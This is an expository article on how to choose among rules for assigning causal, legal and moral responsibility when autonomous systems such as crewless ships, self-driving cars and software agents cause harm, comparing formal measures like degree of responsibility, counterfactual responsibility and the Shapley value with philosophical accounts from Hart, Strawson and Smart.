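# Meta-responsibility reasoning: deciding which rules should assign responsibility in autonomous systems

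## What it means to assign responsibility and to judge the assignment

Meta-responsibility reasoning is reasoning about which rule should determine who is responsible for an outcome. The need for it arises with autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, uncrewed ships and software agents, which act for stretches of time without a person directing each step. When one of them causes harm, a court or an accident investigator has to decide who is responsible, and different rules can give different answers. A rule based on carelessness may assign responsibility to the firm that skipped the maintenance, while a rule that makes producers pay for defective products, however careful they were, may assign it to the manufacturer. A rule that holds people responsible only if they could have prevented the harm on their own may assign it to nobody. Someone then has to decide which rule should apply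 to the case and give reasons.

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented accident that shows how much there is to sort out before assigning responsibility. A crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports, controlled by an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is heading for a crewed vessel but loses the link to the ship before sending a command. The ship switches to autonomous mode, and an AI collision-avoidance system takes over. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses, which nobody has maintained properly. The developers trained the obstacle classifier to cope with a compromised sensor, but these images are worse than it can handle, and it fails to identify the other vessel in time. That vessel's crew expect the ship to obey the international collision regulations. Their tracking equipment shows its position, course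 and speed but not what it will do next, so they realise too late that it will not turn, and they cannot get out of the way. Several of them die, and a large quantity of fuel spills into the sea.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The candidates include the operator, the communications provider, the shipowner, the ship's manufacturer, the sensor maker and the company that built the avoidance system. There is no single answer to which of them is responsible, because "responsible" has several senses. Porter and colleagues use four, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

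Hart also used a ship to make his point, in a story about a drunken sea captain that Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's job made him responsible for the safety of his passengers. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in that he caused it, though he said the winter storms were responsible. Doctors found him responsible for his actions because he had the mental capacities of a sane adult. The courts held him responsible in criminal and civil law, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Confusing these senses does little harm when one man is responsible in all of them, but on the crewless ship different parties can be responsible in different senses for the same deaths.

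Causal responsibility is the broadest of the four. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for it with the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The lost link, the salt on the lenses, the limits of the classifier and the courses of the two ships are together enough to produce a collision. Without the salt, the rest may not be enough, in which case the poor maintenance was a cause. By the same test, the lost link was a cause, and so was the manufacturer's earlier decision that the avoidance system was safe to install, but the test does not rank these causes.

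Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that attach to a position. The operator's role was to steer clear of other vessels. The avoidance system also had a task, but it could have no moral or legal duties, because on this account an AI system is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In the tort of negligence, the main route to compensation in common law countries, the defendant is liable only if they owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm that fell within the scope of the duty. Crimes usually require prohibited conduct together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. In the ship case, Porter and colleagues suppose that the victims' lawyer succeeds against the ship's manufacturer, but they leave open whether the claim is in negligence or under a product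 liability statute. They add that a claimant may be tempted to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person or firm would be much harder.

Moral responsibility has two grades. An outcome is *attributable* to an actor who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The actor is also *accountable*, and deserves blame, if it fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. The shipowner plausibly meets the conditions for attributability, since it could have had the cameras cleaned and could have foreseen what dirty ones might lead to. The manufacturer could have declined to install the system, but it is debatable whether it could have foreseen that the gaps in the classifier might kill people. The failure to send a command is not attributable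 to the operator, who had no working link. If the operator could have warned the crewed vessel by some other means and did not, that is a separate omission for which the operator may well have to answer.

On this account, some of these senses of responsibility depend on others. Liability and moral attributability both require having caused the harm, liability also requires a legal duty, and blame requires a moral duty or standard. None of these conditions is sufficient, so finding who caused the harm, or whose job it was, does not settle who is liable or to blame.

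### When an attribution is unjust

Porter and colleagues state *conditions* for causal, legal and moral responsibility, which must hold for the attribution to be true or just. For role-responsibility, they state *criteria* for judging whether the role was sensible to give to anyone. The role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting a human to take over an automated car instantly fails the achievability criterion. Telling an engineer to deliver on time, when that means cutting corners on safety, creates a conflict of duties.

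They use both to identify two kinds of injustice. In the first, the nearest human bears all the responsibility. Writers call such a person a "liability sink" when the burden is legal and a "moral crumple zone" when it is blame, after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a crash. The real example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge despite well-documented engineering failures. In the second, firms upstream escape responsibility, sometimes by talking as though they had passed their duties on to the machine, which is impossible if a machine cannot hold duties.

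The conditions are useful for showing when an attribution breaks the rule behind it. If an operator had no control, a moral judgement that requires control was wrong. The conditions help less when an attribution follows the rule but still looks unfair. Porter and colleagues accept that the Uber driver was negligent but object that she alone was held responsible, which could partly be remedied by applying the same conditions to more people. The problem goes further in their hospital example, where a clinician who acts on an AI tool's wrong recommendation may bear all the liability. They cite a study that advises hospitals, until product liability for AI changes, to deploy only tools that present information without recommending anything. That advice is a criticism of the current law, and checking whether the clinician was negligent would not reveal that problem with the law.

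### Before and after the event

Role-responsibility is forward-looking, a responsibility for ensuring that something does or does not happen, while liability and blame are backward-looking and concern what has already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the question "What is a person responsible for?", which is about fault when asked after something has gone wrong, but about duties when asked about a parent or an employee on an ordinary day. People often bear backward-looking responsibility because they failed in a forward-looking one, as with the shipowner and the cameras.

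Computer scientists want artificial agents to reason about responsibility both before and after an outcome. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) argues that an ethical agent should anticipate responsibility, so that it doesn't expose itself or others to blame, and attribute responsibility to itself and others afterward, so that it can start repairs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes agents that weigh a strategy's expected reward against the responsibility they may incur by following it.

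The two directions can also conflict. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on responsible innovation, holds that attributing responsibility to innovators for product failures makes them less willing to learn about the defects and to take responsibility for what comes next. The abstract calls this "evident" but offers no measurement, so it is best read as a plausible claim about incentives. If the claim is right, a rule that always identifies the culpable party can still leave products more dangerous than they need to be.

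### Assignment rules as functions

So far "rule" has been a loose word. A *responsibility assignment* is a statement of who is responsible, for what, in which sense and, where it applies, to what degree. An *assignment rule* is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a responsibility assignment. In symbols, which put together pieces from several literatures and follow no single paper, a rule *f* takes a description *s* and returns a set of entries:

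*f*(*s*) = { (*a*, *o*, *k*, *d*), … }

Here *a* is an actor, *o* an occurrence, *k* a sense of responsibility, and *d* a degree, which many rules leave out. The set may be empty, in which case nobody is responsible under that rule.

The same rule can assign responsibility differently when the facts change. Let *f* be the test for moral attributability. In description *s*₁, the link is down and the operator has no other way to reach anyone, so *f*(*s*₁) contains no entry for the operator. In *s*₂, the operator knows that a radio is working and that a warning would give the crew time to turn, but stays silent, so *f*(*s*₂) contains the entry (operator, deaths, moral).

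The assignment rule determines what the description must include. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) separates models based on events, which require facts about what happened and what depended on what, from models based on agents, which also require facts about what the agents could do, alone or together. It then shows that many other facts may matter. A self-driving car turns right at a junction and hits a pedestrian, Alice, whom a building had hidden from it. The car could have swerved off the road. If it did not know that Alice was there, its ignorance may excuse it, unless it could have got that information from another car or a sensor on the building. The manufacturer may have designed the car to put its passengers' safety first, so that its preferences all but ruled out swerving, or a traffic law may have forbidden leaving the road there. A description that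 omits knowledge, preferences or norms excludes every assignment rule that depends on them, and whoever writes it may not notice having made that choice.

The permitted outputs also vary. Dastani and Yazdanpanah allow the driving software to take the place of *a*, provided that it had an alternative. Porter and colleagues allow this only when the responsibility is for causes or tasks, because they hold that software cannot choose not to act as it does. Giving both groups the same crash data would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about what makes a rule acceptable.

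### Applying a rule and judging one

"Was the operator negligent?" is an *object-level* question. Answering it means applying a rule to facts about the link, the radio and what a competent operator would have done. "Should negligence be the test here?" is a *meta-level* question about the rule itself. Those facts do not settle it, so an answer has to appeal to something else, such as fairness to operators, compensation for the families or the effect on the next ship. Grunwald (2011), in *Responsible Innovation*, treats responsibility as a four-place relation in which someone is responsible for something, relative to a body of rules and to the quality of the available knowledge. People take the body of rules as given at the object level and argue about it at the meta level.

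The purpose of an inquiry often makes the meta-level question unavoidable. NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, since causation is only one of the conditions for blame. Their disagreement is not about what happened to any particular patient.

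Some questions fall between the levels. Porter and colleagues ask, but do not answer, when engineers have made a system as safe as possible if no classifier of this type can recognise every obstacle. One could treat this as an ordinary application of the duty of care to new facts. But if nobody has yet said how much uncertainty is tolerable, whoever answers is partly writing the standard.

"Meta" and "higher-order" also have other uses in this field. Some AI ethicists use "meta-responsibility" to mean looking after a network of responsibilities so that those of developers, firms and regulators support one another. Such a network works badly if its rules clash, which is one reason to examine them. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) is about whether anyone is responsible for the gap that exists when nobody is individually responsible for a bad outcome. Despite the name, this is object-level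 reasoning, because it applies a further assignment rule when an earlier one assigns responsibility to nobody. Whether the further rule is a good one to adopt is a meta-level question. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, comes closer to the subject by proposing a shared responsibility to examine "the normative framework itself" that guides the development and use of AI. Meta-responsibility reasoning would be the work of carrying out that examination, whereas Buddeberg's claim is about who owes it.

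"Meta-responsibility reasoning" is not an established term. Formal papers on "reasoning about responsibility" mostly fix a definition and work out who satisfies it. The parts of a meta-level account exist in separate fields. Lawyers compare liability rules, and philosophers argue over the conditions for blame. In logic and game theory, work such as *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) approaches the assignment of responsibility through axioms, which are formal requirements that a rule may satisfy or violate. No published system appears to combine these parts into a procedure that chooses a rule for a given context and justifies the choice.

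## One event under several assignment rules

Two software agents, A and B, work in a distributed system in which a component has failed. Each can run a test that would reveal the failure. A decides first, and B cannot know what A did. Both skip the test, and the failure goes unnoticed, causing a loss of 1. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig use this case in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*. Their test is costly, which gives each agent a reason to leave it to the other, but their measures leave out that cost, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

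| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | no loss | no loss |
| **A skips** | no loss | loss of 1 |

Nobody disputes these facts, so any difference between verdicts comes from the rules. Hiller and colleagues evaluate the case under three rules of their own. The verdicts under the other rules come from applying published definitions to the same facts.

### Causing the loss

Causation is usually all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number. On their account an action is a cause of an outcome, roughly, if the outcome depends on it, either as things stood or after some changes to what else happened. The degree of responsibility is

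*dr* = 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of changes after which the outcome would depend on this one action. An action that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each has degree 1/6.

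With the skipped test, *k* = 0 for both agents, because the failure would have come to light if either had run the test while the other acted as it did. Each therefore has degree 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach with the NESS test. Here the two approaches agree that both agents are causes, since the two skips together were enough for the loss and neither was enough alone.

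A degree of 1 means that the action was decisive, not that it was wrong. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think judging his decision morally would require looking at what else he could have done.

### Being able to prevent it

Counterfactual responsibility starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969, in a paper that argued against it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, follow other recent work in AI in giving "could have done otherwise" a strict meaning. After a bad outcome, an agent is responsible if it had an action *x* such that

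for every combination *y* of the others' actions, (*x*, *y*) avoids the outcome.

A could have prevented the outcome, because running the test would have revealed the failure whatever B did. B could also have prevented it, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a case with the same structure, in which fish die only if two factories both pollute a river. They call this diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a defect in how a group makes decisions, since each factory can blame the other. Letting B see A's choice would not remove the diffusion, because each agent could still have prevented the outcome.

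So far ability and causation give the same verdict, but their criteria differ. Chockler and Halpern can fix B's conduct when they ask what A's test would have changed, whereas counterfactual responsibility requires A's test to work whatever B does. Suppose that each test covers only half the component and both are needed to find the fault. If both agents skip their tests, *k* is now 1, and each agent has degree 1/2. Neither is counterfactually responsible, because neither could have guaranteed alone that the fault would be found.

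*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts a strategy that the agent had at some point during the process, even if it had none at the start. If A runs its half of the test and B, knowing this, skips the other half, B is responsible, because once A had run its half, B could have made sure of finding the fault by running the other.

The wording of the outcome also matters. In an example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories choose where to dump a pollutant. One of them could have guaranteed that the fish in a particular lake would survive, but no factory could have guaranteed at the outset that the fish in all three lakes would. That factory's responsibility depends on whether the charge concerns the one lake or all three.

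Someone who could have prevented an event is also not necessarily at fault for it. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car and broke his neck. In Jiang and Naumov's model of the crash, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did, while the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. He is therefore the only person counterfactually responsible for it, because a rule based only on the ability to prevent the crash ignores that he braked to try to obey the law.

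*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) compares counterfactual responsibility with a rule that holds an agent responsible for what it *sees to*, meaning what it guarantees whatever the others do. A's skip did not guarantee the loss, because B could still have tested, but B's skip did, because A had already skipped. Applied to single actions, this rule makes B alone responsible, even though B did not know that the outcome now depended entirely on it.

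### Knowing and taking risks

Chockler and Halpern deal with ignorance through a separate measure, the degree of blame. It averages the degree of responsibility over the situations *s* that the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable the agent thought them:

*db* = Σ Pr(*s*) × *dr*(*s*)

Let *q* be the probability A assigned to B skipping. If B skips, A's degree of responsibility is 1. If B tests, there is no loss and A's degree is 0, so A's blame is *q*. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live rifle, each has degree of blame 1/10.

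If A and B were each 95% sure that the other would test, each has a blame of only 0.05 for a loss that either could have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on which beliefs go into the formula. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for a patient's death from them if the formula uses what he believed, but may have a great deal if it uses what he should have known. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice to the user, and remark that in court a lawyer would have to argue for which beliefs to use.

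Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a related measure for individuals, which compares the action taken with an alternative:

*blameworthiness* = *δ* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *δ* is how much more likely the agent believed the outcome to be under its action than under the alternative, *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, and *N* is a number, larger than any cost, that sets how much cost counts. The agent's score is the highest value over all alternatives. If the test has no cost, the score is again *q*.

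They then give an example of what goes wrong. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, and does so himself. Since each thinks his own catch makes no difference, each has a blameworthiness near 0, although as a group they are plainly to blame. A and B would also escape blame because of their expectations, but by expecting the best of each other rather than the worst.

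Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, reject both excuses. They assume that agents have free will, and conclude that nobody's beliefs about what others will do can justify an action. They call it "dodging" to argue one's way out of responsibility by such a calculation. This closes the loophole but, taken strictly, would also deny A the excuse that B had run the test every day for a year.

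The three measures in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* also use probabilities for chance events but not for what other agents will do.

**Increase in guaranteed likelihood.** Let *γ*(*v*) be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that remains possible at point *v*, if the agent acts well from there and everything outside its control also goes well. The score for action *a* is

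*γ*(after *a*) − *γ*(before *a*)

When A skips, B may still test, so *γ* stays at 0 and A scores 0. When B then skips too, *γ* rises from 0 to 1 and B scores 1. The paper's table gives 0 for both agents, but the appendix works through only A's decision. Another proof in the appendix, about the two vehicles discussed below, gives a score of 1 to the agent that moves second, so the table's 0 for B seems to be an oversight. The score of 1 is also hard to defend, because B would have scored 0 for the same action if A had tested, and B could not tell whether A had.

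**Risk taking.** A scenario *ζ* settles everything that the agent does not control or know, apart from pure chance. Let *ω*(*v*, *ζ*) be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the agent could achieve from *v* in that scenario. The score is the largest shortfall that the action causes in any scenario:

max over *ζ* of [ *ω*(after *a*, *ζ*) − *ω*(before *a*, *ζ*) ]

A's skip raises the figure from 0 to 1 if B also skips, and changes nothing if B tests. The larger change counts, so A scores 1. B scores 1 by the same reasoning.

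A would score 1 even if B had tested and no loss had followed, because the measure depends on what the action risked. Heitzig and Hiller defend that feature with the example of an agent who fires at an innocent prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. They hold the agent fully responsible either way, since whether the gun was loaded is a matter of luck.

**Negligence.** This score compares an agent's action with the least risky one available, unlike the legal test of the same name. It is the agent's risk-taking score minus the lowest risk-taking score among the available actions. Testing has a risk of 0, so both agents' scores stay at 1.

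The three measures give different scores when no option is safe, as when a self-driving car comes upon a deer. Suppose evading the deer works with probability 0.3, while driving straight on leads to a crash only if the deer stays where it is. Evading scores 0.7 on guaranteed likelihood because the chance of a crash is 70% whatever the deer does, and driving on scores 0. Evading also scores 0.7 on risk taking, because the deer might have moved. Driving on scores 0.3, because evading could have reduced the probability of a crash by at most that much. Negligence subtracts 0.3 from each risk-taking score, leaving 0.4 for evading and 0 for driving on.

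A and B each decide only once, so these are also their final scores. For an agent that decides repeatedly, Hiller and colleagues favour combining the scores *r* as 1 − Π(1 − *r*). A machine operator who twice ignores a warning, with a score of 0.9 each time, gets a combined score of 0.99.

### Dividing the loss

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, borrow from the part of game theory that deals with sharing costs. For any group *S* of agents, let Δ(*S*) be the loss that the group could have avoided by changing its own conduct while everyone else carried on as before. In the skipped test,

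Δ({A}) = 1, Δ({B}) = 1, Δ({A, B}) = 1.

The simplest method is *marginal contribution*, which gives each agent Δ for itself alone. A and B each get 1, so the total blame is 2 for a loss of 1.

The *Shapley value* avoids this by imagining that the agents correct their conduct one after another. If A goes first, A's correction saves the whole loss and B's adds nothing. If B goes first, the credit is B's. Averaged over both orders, each agent gets 1/2. For *n* agents the general formula is

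*β*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*S*) × [ Δ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − Δ(*S*) ], with *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

where the sum runs over all groups *S* that leave out agent *i*. For A, the empty group contributes ½ × (1 − 0) and the group {B} contributes ½ × (1 − 1).

Marginal contribution and the Shapley value use the same three numbers, so no further evidence about A or B could reconcile them. They differ in whether the scores have to add up to the loss. If the scores are used to set compensation, they should add up to the loss, or the victim collects twice. It is much less clear that blame scores should. Heitzig and Hiller consider two people who shoot a third at the same moment. According to some intuitions, and to the legal theory of complicity, each is more than half as responsible as someone who had shot alone. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to object to blame scores that total 2.

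A total of 1 does not determine the shares either. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a method that assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than its Δ. Here any split that adds up to 1 qualifies, including one that gives A all the blame, so the method needs a tie-breaking rule. The Shapley value gives each agent half because it treats agents with equal effects equally.

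Marginal contribution can also fail in the opposite direction. In one of their experiments, four agents each chose between two actions, and the system did well only if at least *m* of them chose action 1. All four chose action 0. When *m* was 1, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the loss, because any one agent could have prevented the whole loss. When *m* was 2, it assigned no blame, because no agent could have reduced the loss alone. The blame assigned by the Shapley value added up to the full loss every time.

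Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1/*m* for each agent in that experiment, which at least stays above 0, but the agents' degrees don't add up to a fixed total either. In the 11–0 election, each of the eleven supporters has a degree of 1/6, for a total of nearly 2, while the Shapley value would give each of them 1/11, for a total of 1.

Deciding how much blame there is and deciding how to share it can be separate steps. Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how blameworthy the fishermen are as a group, which depends on how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. The group is barely blameworthy if the fishermen had no common language, but very blameworthy if a meeting would have been enough. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among the individuals.

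### Roles and operators

None of these calculations uses the fact that an accident investigator might ask for first, namely whose job it was to run the test. Hiller and colleagues point out that their scores depend only on the decision tree and do not change with any duties the agents may have. A role rule needs that extra fact. A simple version is

*f*(*s*) = { (*a*, loss) : *a* had the task of testing, *a* skipped it, and the loss followed }

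If A had the task, A alone is responsible, even though B's test would have worked just as well. If both had it, both are responsible. If nobody had it, the rule returns an empty set, and any complaint has to be against whoever should have assigned the task.

Traffic research has the closest formal relatives of this rule. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, describe an approach called responsibility-sensitive safety. It prescribes a "proper response" for every vehicle and holds those that depart from it responsible for collisions. They object that this leaves out causation. Their own metric asks how much one agent's action reduced another's safe options, compared with the action that social or legal norms would lead people to expect:

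(*V* if expected − *V* as it was) / *V* if expected

where *V* is the size of the other agent's set of collision-free actions. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero, and limits the result to between −1 and 1.) The norm enters as a baseline, so changing what people expect of a driver changes how much that driver counts as having caused.

Strict liability of the operator, meaning the firm that runs the system, takes the verdict away from the agents altogether:

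*f*(*s*) = { (operator, loss, legal, 1) } whenever the operator's system caused the loss

The operator's liability is 1 however carefully it chose and supervised the agents, and A and B have none. Jiang and Naumov take a similar position in a footnote, suggesting that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now. The operator's 1 measures legal liability and A's 1 measures causation, so the two conflict only if someone uses the causal score to decide who pays.

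### Two vehicles on one road

The skipped test is a mild case, because each agent had an option that was safe whatever the other did. Neither agent has such an option in Hiller and colleagues' other main example, where two self-driving vehicles are heading straight for each other. They will miss if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, but neither knows what the other will do. The northbound vehicle swerves right and the southbound one swerves left, so both end up on the east side of the road and crash, with a loss of 1.

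If either vehicle had gone the other way while its counterpart moved as it did, they would not have collided. Each therefore has degree of responsibility 1, marginal contribution 1 and Shapley value 1/2, as A and B did. The values of Δ are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only Δ assigns responsibility the same way in both, even though A ignored a safe option and the vehicles had none.

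Under counterfactual responsibility, neither vehicle is responsible, because neither had a swerve that guaranteed safety. This leaves a responsibility gap. The gap would close if the southbound vehicle could see the other one move first. It could then match the move, and it alone would be responsible if it didn't.

The risk-taking rule gives each vehicle a score of 1, since whichever side it chose, the other vehicle might have made a choice that led to a crash. The negligence rule gives each vehicle 0, because the alternative was just as risky and so the full score is subtracted. The first result assigns each vehicle responsibility it could not avoid, since it had no better option, while the second leaves no one responsible for the crash. Hiller and colleagues prove that every rule in a large class has one of these two problems.

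The increase in guaranteed likelihood is 0 for the vehicle that comes first in the decision tree and 1 for the other. This is awkward if they swerve at the same instant, because each decision point in the tree belongs to a single agent and the modeller still has to put one vehicle first.

The two measures based on beliefs also give different results here. Let *q* be the probability that the northbound vehicle assigned to the other vehicle making the move that leads to a crash. The northbound vehicle's degree of blame is *q*, as before. Unlike degree of blame, Friedenberg and Halpern's individual measure of blameworthiness compares the swerve with the alternative. Swerving the other way would have led to a crash with probability 1 − *q*, so the vehicle's blameworthiness is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. At *q* = 1/2, the vehicle has a degree of blame of 1/2 and a blameworthiness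 of 0.

On real roads, a convention solves the problem. If vehicles in this situation must swerve right, a role rule holds the southbound vehicle responsible because it swerved left, and clears the other. George and colleagues' metric would not hold the southbound vehicle responsible, at least if the two swerves are the only options. The other vehicle had one safe move whichever way the southbound vehicle swerved, so the reduction is 0. Under strict liability, the problem of division returns if the vehicles have different operators, because both are liable whatever care they took and something else has to decide how much each pays.

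### Different facts or different division

Comparing rules in pairs shows why they disagree. Marginal contribution and the Shapley value differ only in how they divide the loss. The degree of responsibility and counterfactual responsibility differ in the facts they use. The degree of responsibility holds the other vehicle's swerve fixed, whereas counterfactual responsibility requires a move that works whichever way that vehicle swerves. Risk taking and negligence use the same facts about what the vehicles knew, but only negligence excuses them for having had no better option. The role rule uses a fact about duties that the other rules do not. Some pairs differ in both the facts they use and how they divide the loss. For example, the Shapley value gives each vehicle 1/2 and negligence gives each 0, and changing only the division would not make them agree.

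Different kinds of disagreement about responsibility are settled in different ways. If an investigator and a manufacturer disagree because only one of them takes knowledge into account, they can argue about whether ignorance should excuse, and then check the logs to see what the vehicle's sensors had detected. If they agree on all of that but one assigns responsibility as "1 each" and the other as "half each", the logs won't help, and they need to decide whether they are dividing a bill or judging conduct.

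In the table, *q* is the probability that one agent gave to the other agent making the choice that leads to the loss. The northbound vehicle comes first in the decision tree.

| Rule | What it counts | Skipped test (A, B) | Vehicles (northbound, southbound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | causation | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Degree of blame | causation, beliefs | *q* each | *q* each |
| Individual blameworthiness | beliefs, alternatives, cost | *q* each | 2*q* − 1 each, or 0 if negative |
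| Counterfactual responsibility | ability | both | neither |
| Increase in guaranteed likelihood | effect of the action at the point reached | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Risk taking | what the agent could not rule out | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Negligence (as a measure) | the same, less unavoidable risk | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Marginal contribution | causation, with no fixed total | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | causation, with the loss as the total | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
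| Role rule | duties | whoever had the task and skipped it | southbound, if the convention is to swerve right |
| Strict liability | causation, position as operator | operator pays 1 | operator pays 1; two operators need a further rule for shares |

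## Moral grounds for preferring one rule to another

An investigator choosing among the rules for the crash of the two vehicles could prefer one for several kinds of moral reasons. The rule may give people what they deserve, using it may lead to better outcomes in the future, or it may give each of several principles the weight that the case calls for. These reasons can conflict. It is hard to argue that an operator deserves to pay for a collision that no amount of care would have prevented, but making the operator pay may reduce collisions.

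### What people deserve

P.F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) starts from how people react to one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you have reason to resent only the contempt. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, indignation and similar feelings "reactive attitudes". They are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions, and holding someone responsible means being prepared to feel them toward that person.

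Not knowing, or being pushed, excuses a person for one act but leaves them open to resentment for others. Early childhood or severe mental illness exempts a person more generally. Other people then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, trying to manage, treat or train the person rather than quarrel with them. On the crewless ship, the operator who had no working link has an excuse. Resentment and similar attitudes don't apply to the avoidance system at all, because it is incapable of regard for the other crew, and the sensible response is to repair it or take it out of service.

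By this standard, blame must fit what a party's conduct expressed. A rule that counts only causation fails when used to assign blame, because it treats an accident and an insult alike. If people had been steering the two vehicles, the risk-taking measure would fail too, because it would give a full score to drivers who had no safer option and showed no disregard for anyone.

R. Jay Wallace argued in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that it is unfair to hold people to a moral demand unless they can grasp the reasons for it and control their conduct accordingly. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that extends this idea beyond blame, so that how fair it is to make someone pay compensation also depends on how responsible they were for the harm. On this view, an operator who took every precaution and still has to pay can object that this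 is unfair, even if nobody thinks badly of them.

Unforeseen harms are the hard cases for this standard. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home with a lifting robot that adapts to each resident. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Its developers had worked with physical therapists to make it safe. Porter argues that the injury is still attributable to the people who delegated the task to the robot, both those who deployed it in the home and those who designed and approved it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose in delegating did not morally justify the risk. Since the robots spare the staff heavy and exhausting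 work, Tom's injury might well be attributable to several people without any of them being to blame.

Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, reaches a similar view with a different example. Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's furniture and then only supervises. The dog decides how to tear the furniture apart, but Jackson is responsible for the damage because he chose the goal. Köhler thinks machines are like the dog, since they choose means to ends that people set. But Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed, whereas the care home did not want Tom hurt. The example shows that leaving the details to someone else does not excuse a result one ordered, but it gives much weaker support for blaming people for a result nobody wanted.

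Strawson's starting point also opens the standard to a more general objection. People have often resented the wrong parties, for example when a community blames a whole family for one member's crime. If being responsible means being a fitting target of the attitudes people actually have, it is unclear how a whole community could be mistaken. Strawson made this objection harder to answer by holding that the practice of holding people responsible, taken as a whole, neither needs nor allows an outside justification.

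His defenders can reply that the practice leaves plenty of room for criticism by its own standards. Someone who still resents a person after learning that the injury was an accident is wrong by a standard they use themselves. So is a community that blames a son for his father's crime while accepting "I had nothing to do with it" from everyone else. This reply works well against rules that put all the blame for what a machine does on the nearest human, but less well where there is no settled excuse to extend, as may be true of a learning system that its makers cannot fully predict.

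### What blame achieves

J.J.C. Smart's "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961) offers a plainer test, which is whether holding someone responsible can change that person's behaviour. The threat of punishment may get a boy who was too lazy to do his homework to do it tomorrow, but it is useless if he could not understand the work. Smart thought this difference was enough to make sense of holding the lazy boy responsible. He rejected the further idea that the boy deserves to suffer because he could have acted otherwise with everything about him and his situation exactly the same. On the crewless ship, Smart's test favours blaming the shipowner, who can have the cameras cleaned next time, over blaming an operator whose link was down.

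Strawson argued against views that justify blame by its good effects. He thought these effects were the wrong sort of reason for blame because they leave out what the person did to deserve it. If prosecuting an innocent maintenance worker would frighten the whole industry into cleaning its cameras, then judging blame by its effects, case by case, seems to justify the prosecution. This test also does not easily explain why a dog that responds to scolding is not morally responsible for what it chewed.

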